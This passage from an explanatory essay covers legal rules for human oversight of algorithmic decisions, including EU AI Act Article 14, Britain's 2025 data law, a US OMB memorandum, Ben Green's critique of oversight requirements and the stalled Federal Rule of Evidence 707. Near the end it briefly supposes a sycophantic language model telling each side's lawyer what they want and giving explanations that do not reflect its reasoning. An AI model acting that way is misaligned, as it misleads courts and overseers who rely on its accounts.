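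Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires that overseers can remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here.

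Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. Article 14 also doesn't mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence, which can do as much harm.

For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras, the Act usually requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the procedure Berger and colleagues tested, except that under the Act both people know the machine's conclusion before they look.

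Britain changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also relaxed the rule, so organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

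The British and European tests can give different results because the British test concerns how much effort a person makes, while the European test concerns how much influence the score has. Suppose a caseworker spends an hour on a file, finds no reason to doubt the algorithm, and adopts its score, as happens with nearly every file. The decision is probably not solely automated in Britain, because the caseworker was meaningfully involved. But the score itself might count as the decision in the EU, because the office draws strongly on it.

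An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some cases. The memorandum doesn't bind state courts or county child protection offices, which use many of the best-studied risk scores.

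This approach requires more checks as an agency gives AI more weight, but doesn't limit that weight. It is better suited to tasks like forecasting unemployment, where capping an accurate algorithm's weight would only make decisions worse. A cap makes more sense in sentencing, which isn't only about predicting crime. The weakness of relying on checks is that each agency judges for itself whether its AI is a principal basis for a decision, and an agency that wants to avoid the extra work has a reason to say it isn't.

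### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep discretion, and some required human oversight to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the research shows they mostly can't. People defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and may add biases of their own.

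Green's second, more damaging point is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The court had no study validating COMPAS for Wisconsin and little idea of how the tool worked, but it let judges use it partly because it trusted them to weigh the score properly.

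Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of human oversight can cite workers who did better than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny's screeners were more likely to investigate families whose scores were wrongly low, and the Colorado teams seem to have protected children better with a score they didn't follow. These workers had information the algorithm lacked and time to discuss it. The results show that oversight can work in some offices, but they don't refute Green, who asks for this kind of evidence.

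Human officials may also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit can explain to an official that the records confuse them with a relative, and the official can correct the mistake. Green could fairly answer that this helps only if officials feel free to depart from the algorithm, which the Polish clerks did not. It is unclear what an agency should do when it can't prove that oversight works. Usually it can either let the algorithm decide alone or go back to officials working without one, and few agencies have tested how accurate their officials were.

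Agencies could collect the evidence Green wants without a large trial. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners notice. A job centre could test its staff with invented files that carry plainly wrong scores. If staff accept 80% of the wrong scores, the agency can't honestly tell a court that their oversight is meaningful. None of the rules described here specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch.

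### Experts, software and proposed Rule 707

Courts have long had rules for advice they can't fully assess themselves. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the witness is qualified and that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods applied reliably. The opposing lawyer can then question the expert in front of the jury about mistakes, assumptions and who is paying for the testimony.

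These checks don't always cover software. A technician might testify that a face recognition program found a match without knowing anything about how the program works. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because no expert gives an opinion. The rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out second-hand statements, probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

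The committee, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. If software output would count as expert opinion coming from a person, a party offering it without an expert would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Under a revised draft from May 2026, the party would ordinarily need an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the opposing party reasonable notice.

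The committee's draft guidance says that a court should usually reject the output of a process nobody can explain, but that studies showing a low error rate can make up for the lack of an explanation. This is a sensible compromise, and DeepMind's hurricane model would probably pass. Most courts, however, have no records comparable to the Hurricane Center's. The guidance also says courts should check that any tests involved circumstances and people similar to those in the case.

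Evidence that met the standard would be admitted, but the jury would still have to decide how much to believe it, and cross-examination matters most at that stage. A lawyer can ask a psychologist whether their prediction would change if the defendant had a job, and watch them hesitate. Furman reports that the committee is concerned that software can't be questioned this way. In its draft, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors. It also suggests that opponents could challenge the output with other data, experts or inconsistent results from the same system.

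Software can be tested more extensively than a human witness can be questioned. An expert with access to the system could change one fact at a time, run it a thousand times and measure how much each fact affected the result. The Court of Justice similarly suggested telling people how different data would have changed their score. In *Loomis*, Northpointe prevented such testing by keeping its software secret for commercial reasons.

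Language models complicate the comparison because they can answer questions. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion, and a sycophantic model could give each side's lawyer the answer they wanted. An expert who contradicted themselves this way would lose credibility and might be charged with lying under oath.

The proposed Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Loomis even if it had been in effect. He argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin didn't consider this because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The federal rules also exempt sentencing, as well as bail hearings. A face-matching program used as evidence before a jury could therefore have to pass a stricter test than a score used to help decide whether someone waits for trial in jail.

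The proposal is not in force and may never be. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Of these, 3 supported the proposal without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. According to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

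In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above it agreed in June and sent the draft back for more study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster, and its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text ready in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated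 evidence* (2026).

Human experts have started to use AI themselves. So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, reports that a British judge has told expert witnesses to be open about it, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council. If experts don't disclose that they used AI, a court could mistake their agreement with an AI analysis for independent confirmation.
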